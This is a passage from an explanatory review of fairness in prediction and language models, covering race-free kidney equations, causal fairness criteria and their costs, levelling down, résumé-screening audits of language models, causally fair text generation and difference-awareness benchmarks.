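The effect is large outside the United States too. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, a commentary from October 2026, discusses a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Switching from the 2009 equation to a race-free version from 2021 lowered the estimates for African Surinamese and Ghanaian residents by 9 to 10 units and left the others almost unchanged. Researchers have to measure filtration directly to learn which estimate is more accurate, and Khor and colleagues cite studies in which equations without race underestimated filtration unequally in Black and white patients.

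### Fair policies that everyone would want to change

Causal criteria restrict particular influences instead of the whole gap, but they can be costly too. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that several of them almost always lead to a policy that every member of a large class of decision-makers would agree to replace. Their example is a college with a limited number of places. Each decision-maker values the admission of an applicant with record x at

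u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group, otherwise 0).

The weight on diversity, λ, is zero or more and differs between decision-makers. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy that fits the available places is better by everyone's standard.

The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two relatives of equalized odds. One of these relatives, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. The theorem assumes that decision-makers rank the applicants within each group in the same order and agree on whether admitting a given applicant does more good than harm. It also assumes that applicants' values are spread out smoothly, with no large cluster at exactly the same value.

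For counterfactual equalized odds and two groups, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a policy admits an applicant with a 60% chance of graduating and rejects one from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping them would produce more graduates and the same diversity, so everyone would prefer it. A policy that cannot be improved in this way must admit everyone above some threshold in each group.
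2. Two groups have two thresholds. The number of places and the requirement of equal rates among future graduates are enough to determine both.
3. Nothing is left to adjust so that the rates among non-graduates also match. They could match only by coincidence, and a slight change in the pool of applicants would end it.

"Almost always" means that such coincidences are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board. The result does not always apply to a weaker criterion, which requires only that rejected applicants in each group would have graduated at the same rate. In the admissions example, however, this criterion also fails.

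The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. A third belonged to the under-represented group and had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered their preparation and their test scores. The paper's equations give average scores of 51 for this group and 60 for the other. The committee saw only race and test score. For every criterion tested, the best policy that satisfied it produced both fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy.

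Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it forced the college to admit everyone by lottery with a 50% chance. A path-specific rule that forbade only race's influence on test scores through opportunities had the same result. If the highest chance of admission under some policy is 80%, the rule requires the applicants with that chance to have had the same chance, on average, with the other race. They could then have had any test score, so the average covers everyone of that race. Since nobody's chance exceeds 80%, the average can be 80% only if everyone of that race has exactly that chance. Applying the same argument to them shows that everyone of the first race has an 80% chance too.

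The lottery arises only if race affects test scores unpredictably. If race lowered every score by exactly 9 points, the college could satisfy the rule with thresholds 9 points apart. The result also applies only when the rule must hold among people with identical records. Versions of the rule that compare broader averages avoid the lottery, although there are usually better policies than the ones they allow, too.

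### Whose preferences count?

The theorem's "everyone" includes only people who judge policies by graduation and diversity and want no less of either, so it excludes anyone who objects in principle to a separate threshold for each race, even if that improves both results. Since the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard, American colleges also cannot lawfully adopt many of the better policies.

The objection matters less where people agree on the goal. In an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues contrast admissions with diabetes screening. A health system could in principle screen everyone, so no patient has to give up a test for another, and each mainly wants a test if its benefits exceed its risks. Few people would defend a rule that withheld useful tests to make the rates equal.

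Another reply is that a policy can be efficient at an unfair goal. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) proposes changing the goal instead of restricting the policy. The analyst names *essential features*, which play much the same role as resolving variables. A goal is fair if someone who knew these features could not achieve more of it by also learning the sensitive attribute. For example, an employer who wants to maximise customers served gains by guessing which applicants will take parental leave, even when they know how well each applicant would work. Measuring each employee's hours against the average for people with the same leave status removes that incentive.

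They also show how restricting the policy can go wrong when the goal is bad. Suppose a college wants to admit only members of one group, but must admit equally able people from both groups at the same rate. If ability varies less in the favoured group, its members are more common in the middle of the range. The college then best achieves its goal by admitting only middling applicants and rejecting the ablest.

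In their own simulated admissions, with the test score as the essential feature, the fair goal required majority applicants to have a 7-percentage-point higher chance of graduating than minority applicants. The college then had 97 fewer graduates in total (25,573 instead of 25,670), but 394 more from the minority group. This policy is efficient in Nilforoshan and colleagues' sense, since it amounts to choosing λ = 0.07. But that value depends on which feature is treated as essential. If it were graduation itself, the original goal would already be fair and λ would be zero.

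On the COMPAS data, Jørgensen and colleagues treated only the degree of the charge as essential. Their adjustment lowered the average predicted risk of African-American defendants from 56% to 44%, close to the 43% for white defendants, and made predictions somewhat less accurate. If the records are right and prior offences are a legitimate predictor, the new predictions understate the average risk of African-American defendants by about 12 percentage points.

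### Levelling down

Equalising results can leave one group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*. Suppose a lung cancer model finds 90 of every 100 future cases among white patients and 70 among Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model finds 78, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could then equalise the rates only by missing 12 more of every 100 cases among white patients, which would not help any Black patients.

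Software tends to do this because developers usually ask for equality with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy least, so the software changes some in each group, upward in one and downward in the other. Raising the worse-off group all the way would reduce accuracy more, because it would mean overriding predictions that are more likely to be right.

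Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular toolkits with the developers' own tutorial code. They ran Fairlearn on the Adult data with three criteria, allowing larger decision trees so that the model could treat the sexes differently. Each time, the toolkit improved the chosen rate for one sex and worsened it for the other. AI Fairness 360 did the same on German credit data. Such losses don't appear in the usual reports, which give only the difference between groups. These tasks only predicted incomes and credit ratings, so the tests show how the software behaves, not how much harm it does. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods lowered the average detection rate in every group.

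Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for each group. A minimum of 75% would require the cancer model to find at least 75 of every 100 cases among Black patients and let it keep finding 90 among white patients. Someone still has to choose the minimum and accept the false alarms needed to reach it. It is also harder to apply a minimum to jobs or university places, where admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another. This loss is not levelling down, because someone else gains.

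### Before removing a dependence

Suppose a hospital's model flags 10% of group a and 20% of group b, in line with its records. Before equalising the rates, the hospital can relabel a sample of the records. This might show that only 16% of group b are ill and that one clinic wrongly diagnosed the other 4%. Correcting those diagnoses would remove 4 points of the gap without creating any errors. If the groups are equally large, closing the remaining 6 points would give at least 3% of people a wrong result.

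The hospital can also count how many new missed cases and false alarms each group would have. It should count them at the threshold its doctors will use, since a model can look fairer on one measure and worse on another, as the recurrence models did. Counts are useful because a difference of a few percentage points in a small group may represent only one or two patients.

If only some of the influences are objectionable, the hospital may be able to remove those alone. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures how much removing the effect along one causal path increases a predictor's error, and compares that increase with the reduction in the gap between groups. The increases for the separate paths add up to the increase from removing them all. On several real data sets, removing an effect almost always made predictions less accurate, although if the recorded labels are biased, part of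 the apparent loss of accuracy comes from correcting that bias.

Sometimes a better measurement makes the choice unnecessary. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) describes equations for estimating kidney function that can use cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle mass than creatinine's does. A doctor who can measure it has less need to guess a patient's muscle mass from their race.

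## Language models that screen applicants, write profiles and answer questions about groups

Medical models like these take a fixed list of inputs and predict one outcome, so anyone can check whether race is on the list. A language model is harder to check because it reads and writes ordinary text, so a résumé can reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity without stating it. When asked for a fictional biography, a model can also generate a person's education, job and salary all at once, although the job depends on the education and the salary depends on both.

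### Clues in an anonymous résumé

Removing names from résumés leaves many other clues to applicants' ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore. They used details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to signal four ethnicities and two genders, then had 18 language models compare or score the résumés. According to *Beyond the Name* (2026), the languages applicants listed were the strongest clue to their ethnicity in that study, with an accuracy score of 0.97 out of 1.

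But an employer who deletes languages from every résumé can no longer find a Tamil speaker for a post that needs one.

Language models can also add clues about a sensitive attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote German résumés from anonymised profiles supplied by a job-matching company. Every model family examined produced wording associated with gender, so a second model screening these résumés could respond to gender even though the profiles had omitted it.

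The format of an audit can make a model appear to have a bias it does not have. *Beyond the Name* had nine models make 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times the other's, far below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. The researchers traced this ratio to the format of the test and the position of the résumés. For example, a model that has to choose between two equally good candidates may tend to pick the first one.

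### 60,884 synthetic résumés

An audit that changes only the name on a résumé removes the real relationship between group and qualifications, so it cannot show how much of a gap between groups comes from qualifications. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a set of 60,884 synthetic résumés that keeps this relationship.

Each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education came from the 2023 American Community Survey. Years of experience came from a model fitted to a long-running survey of American households, first names from Social Security records, and surnames from the census. A program turned each profile into a résumé using fixed rules. The applicants were nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

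Yu and colleagues divided the mediators into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and state). They measured the effect of sex or race through each set, along with the direct effect, which bypasses both. The two sets of mediators may influence each other, so the result can depend on which one the analyst changes first. Suppose a model's average score for a group of men would be

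- 60 if they had the qualifications and proxies they would have had as women,
- 64 if only their qualifications changed to what they are as men,
- 61 if only their proxies changed,
- 67 if both changed.

Changing the qualifications first adds 4 points, and changing them second adds 6. The researchers average the results from the two orders, which gives 5 points for qualifications and 2 for proxies.

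Four models scored the résumés from 0 to 100 as text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Four scored them as images, with and without a synthetic photo: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. None of these is a current model, so the results show what such an audit can find but not how today's models behave. Five occupations, three formats, two sensitive attributes and four models per combination made 120 test cases.

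| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, though the résumé stated neither sex nor race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

These patterns can occur together. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for male and female software developers, for example, differed by only 0.03 points. Qualifications raised men's scores by 1.6 points, while proxies raised women's by 0.8 and the direct effect raised them by another 0.9. Because these effects nearly cancelled out, an auditor who compared only average scores would have missed all three.

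An effect counted as present if its 95% interval excluded zero. An effect that is really zero would still count as present about once in 20 tries, so some of the rarer patterns may be due to chance. Chance alone cannot explain the 49 direct effects in 80 cases, since it would produce only about four.

### What was the direct effect?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred applicants' sex or race from other details, such as names or education levels, and used it in the score. But by the study's own definitions, an influence that runs through a name or education level is not a direct effect, because a name is a proxy and education is a qualification.

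More likely, the analysis measured the mediators too coarsely. The résumés contained nothing that depended on sex or race except through the recorded variables. Without a photo, a man and a woman with the same name, state, education, experience and age would have the same résumé, apart from random details such as the names of invented employers. If the analysis had used the mediators' exact values, the direct effect would have been zero.

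To get stable estimates, however, the researchers sorted seven levels of education into three groups and the states into four regions. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and also by the age group each name suggested. Any difference inside a group could then appear as a direct effect. For example, the lowest education group contained people who had only finished high school and people with some college education. If 60% of the women in it and 40% of the men had some college education, and a model gave 5 points for that, the analysis would find a direct effect of 1 point in favour of women, even though a qualification caused the difference.

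The estimates also depend on predicting how men would score with women's names, which few men have. An error in this prediction raises one effect and lowers the other. This may be why Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scoring accountants' résumés as text, showed a direct effect of 5.3 points in favour of men and a proxy effect of 6.2 points in favour of women, but an overall difference of 1.1 points. Rescoring the same résumés with other names would show how strongly the model responds to names without this prediction.

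The evidence from photos is stronger, because a photo shows the applicant's apparent sex and race directly. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. In InternVL2-8B's scores for construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points.

### Writing a profile with only the permitted effects

A language model that writes about fictional people generates their attributes as well as evaluating them. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plecko (2026) measured direct, indirect and spurious effects in generated output and in real survey data. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) propose a way to remove chosen effects from the output and keep others.

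In one example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. Each prompt gives a person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes the person's education, employment status and salary. The analyst accepts differences that arise through education and wants to remove the rest.

Take an invented example in which 60% of men and 50% of women have a degree. Among people with a degree, 90% of men and 80% of women work full-time. Among those without one, 70% of men and 60% of women do. Everyone earns a base salary of $30,000. A degree adds $20,000, full-time work adds $15,000 and being a man adds $5,000. Men then earn $59,300 on average and women $50,500, a gap of $8,800 that has four parts.

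| Path | Part of the gap | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| sex → salary | $5,000 | no |
| sex → employment → salary | $1,500 | no |
| sex → education → salary | $2,000 | yes |
| sex → education → employment → salary | $300 | yes |

A model that imitated the population perfectly would reproduce the whole gap, and a filter that gave both sexes the same average salary would remove it all. The analyst wants a gap of $2,300. Causally Fair Generation works toward this in five steps:

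1. *Extract the concepts.* A language model lists the attributes in the request and notes which ones the user has supplied (here sex and age) and which the story must add.
2. *Fit the population.* A statistical model estimates from survey data how the attributes occur together.
3. *Obtain a causal graph.* The system takes one from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. *Choose the effects and adapt the data.* The user selects the direct, indirect or spurious effects to remove and names any variables that make a path acceptable. The program fairadapt then changes the data in causal order, keeping each person's rank. For example, a woman at the 70th percentile of salaries for comparable women would get the 70th-percentile salary for comparable men.
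5. *Write the text.* The system draws a complete record from the adapted data, tells the language model to write a story with exactly those values, and checks the result.

The language model does not choose anyone's salary in the final story, so the method works with a commercial model whose internal workings are secret.

As with resolving variables, a path is permitted if it contains at least one variable from a set B that the user has named. To make sure that the permitted effects can be calculated, B should be *backward closed*:

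parents(V) ∩ descendants(A) ⊆ B, for every V in B.

If B contains a variable, it must also contain every direct cause of that variable that the sensitive attribute influences. In the example, a set containing only education meets this condition, because the only direct cause of education besides sex is age, which sex does not influence. A set containing only employment does not meet it, because sex influences education, which influences employment.

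If the set contained only employment, the path sex → education → employment → salary would be permitted and the path sex → education → salary would be forbidden. This is the kite pattern from the postal code and loan example, with education in place of the postal code. The system can still produce an answer in such cases by assuming that people would keep their rank if their circumstances changed, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

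### Requests in the opposite order

A user can also supply the later attributes and ask for the earlier ones. For example, the prompt might describe a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and ask for the person's sex. Salary can be evidence about a person's sex even though it does not cause it.

The system adapts the population before it makes the prediction. Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are men, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women earn at least $52,000. A 40-year-old who earns that much then has a 67% probability of being a man. If the adaptation removes every effect of sex on salary, 60% of both groups earn that much and the probability is 50%. Okanović and colleagues proved that once the directed effects are completely removed, the predicted sex depends only on the background variables, such as age.

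A prompt that supplies some of the intermediate attributes is harder to handle. If a user enters a real woman's education and asks for her salary, the request already reflects any influence her sex had on her education. The system could remove that influence only by overwriting what the user entered.

### How much the method removed

Okanović and colleagues tested four models on three American surveys and an artificial population. The newest models were Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. The table shows, in percentage points, the average size of each effect on the last attribute in the sequence, such as a low salary or diabetes. No paths were exempt.

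| Effect removed | Original data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The results were less clear when the researchers permitted the paths through education in the artificial population. They tried to remove only the direct effect of sex on having a low salary, but it fell from 6.65 to 2.25 points, so about a third of it remained.

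The method was supposed to remove every effect of sex on salary except the part through education. The total gap fell from 9.27 points to 4.15, but the indirect effect rose from 6.96 points in the original population to 7.26 in the resulting stories. The researchers consider the indirect effect consistent with keeping the permitted paths. However, the original 6.96 points also include the forbidden path sex → employment → salary, which widens the gap in the same direction, so removing that path should have made the indirect effect smaller.

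Another language model extracted the attributes from the stories, and in a separate check its answers matched the values given to the writing model at least 98.7% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the stories state the intended facts, but not how they portray people. A story could give a woman the right salary and still stereotype her. The method also needs representative population data and a correct causal graph, which a language model may fail to supply.

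### When the right answer differs between groups

A developer can also overcorrect a model so that it ignores differences that matter. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite this episode as a failure to distinguish between prejudice and a relevant difference. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

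They divide such tests into three kinds:

- *Descriptive* tests ask about facts, such as whether American law lets a synagogue consider religion when it hires a director.
- *Normative* tests ask for a value judgement, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.
- *Correlation* tests ask a model to complete a phrase like "The woman worked as" and compare the result with the same phrase about a man. They do not specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

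Wang and colleagues wrote only descriptive and normative questions, because a correlation test has no clear right answer. They created four scenarios of each kind with 2,000 questions per scenario, or 16,000 in total. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each scenario's questions and treats them alike in the other half. Many questions are rewordings of others. For example, the 1,000 legal questions in which groups differ come from only 66 situations.

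*Difference awareness* is the share of the questions about real differences that a model answers correctly. *Context awareness* is

c / (c + f),

where c is the number of those correct answers and f is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. For example, a model that correctly identifies 600 of the 1,000 differences and wrongly reports 200 others scores 60% for difference awareness and 600/800 = 75% for context awareness. Guessing gives about 33% on both.

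The researchers tested ten models from the Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better context awareness but not better difference awareness.

They also tested four prompts that tell a model to avoid bias, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every scenario, most of all in the normative ones. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a scenario about which religious groups could claim asylum, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered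 context awareness.

An answer marked wrong on a normative question may reflect a disagreement rather than a factual error, unlike a wrong answer about occupational statistics. In one scenario, the question is whether more effort should go into recruiting either of two groups as management analysts, and "Black Americans" is marked correct because they are underrepresented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action could know the statistics and still answer that neither group needs extra effort. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

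### Results for newer models

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They asked 250 questions from each scenario in 22 formats, which differed in how they listed the answer options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows GPT-5.5's lowest and highest scores across these formats.

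| Scenario | Difference awareness | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Countries' religious make-up | 20–30% | 22–37% |
| Groups' share of an occupation | 85–90% | 52–56% |
| Discrimination law | 75–79% | 77–89% |
| Asylum claims | 46–68% | 54–78% |
| Harmful assumptions | 14–40% | 96–99% |
| Harmful phrases | 26–55% | 86–93% |
| Affirmative action | 70–88% | 74–86% |
| Cultural appropriation | 47–61% | 95–99% |

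GPT-5.5 made both kinds of error, depending on the topic. When comparing the harm of two assumptions, it seldom reported a difference that did not exist, but it missed most of the differences that do exist by the test's standard. On occupations, it found most of the real differences but also reported many false ones.

For a typical model and scenario, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in difference awareness. That figure compares the format's effect only with random variation between repeated runs, so it can be high even when scores hardly change. GPT-5.5's difference awareness varied across formats by only 4 percentage points in the legal scenario, but by 26 points for harmful assumptions and 30 for harmful phrases. A score from a single format can therefore be misleading.

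Asking a model to correct its own bias can make it perform worse. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that this lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by 13.5 points across tests of general reasoning and fairness. The researchers suggest that such models either over-correct or lose track of their reasoning. A model they had trained to correct itself improved slightly.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative scenarios. In their method, they first ask a model whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then ask it for an answer based on that decision. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and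 scenario.

They also searched seven smaller models for artificial neurons associated with each principle. Under an ordinary prompt, six of the seven favoured equal treatment in more than 70% of the situations. Switching off the neurons associated with recognising differences lowered difference awareness by an average of 17%.

The two-step prompt did not reliably help models recognize when a difference matters. Half the questions in each scenario call for different treatment, but GPT-5.6-Luna chose it for 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' first-step decisions with the correct ones. This improved results on affirmative action and cultural appropriation but had little effect on the questions about harmful assumptions and phrases, where the models sometimes did just as well when given the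 wrong decision.
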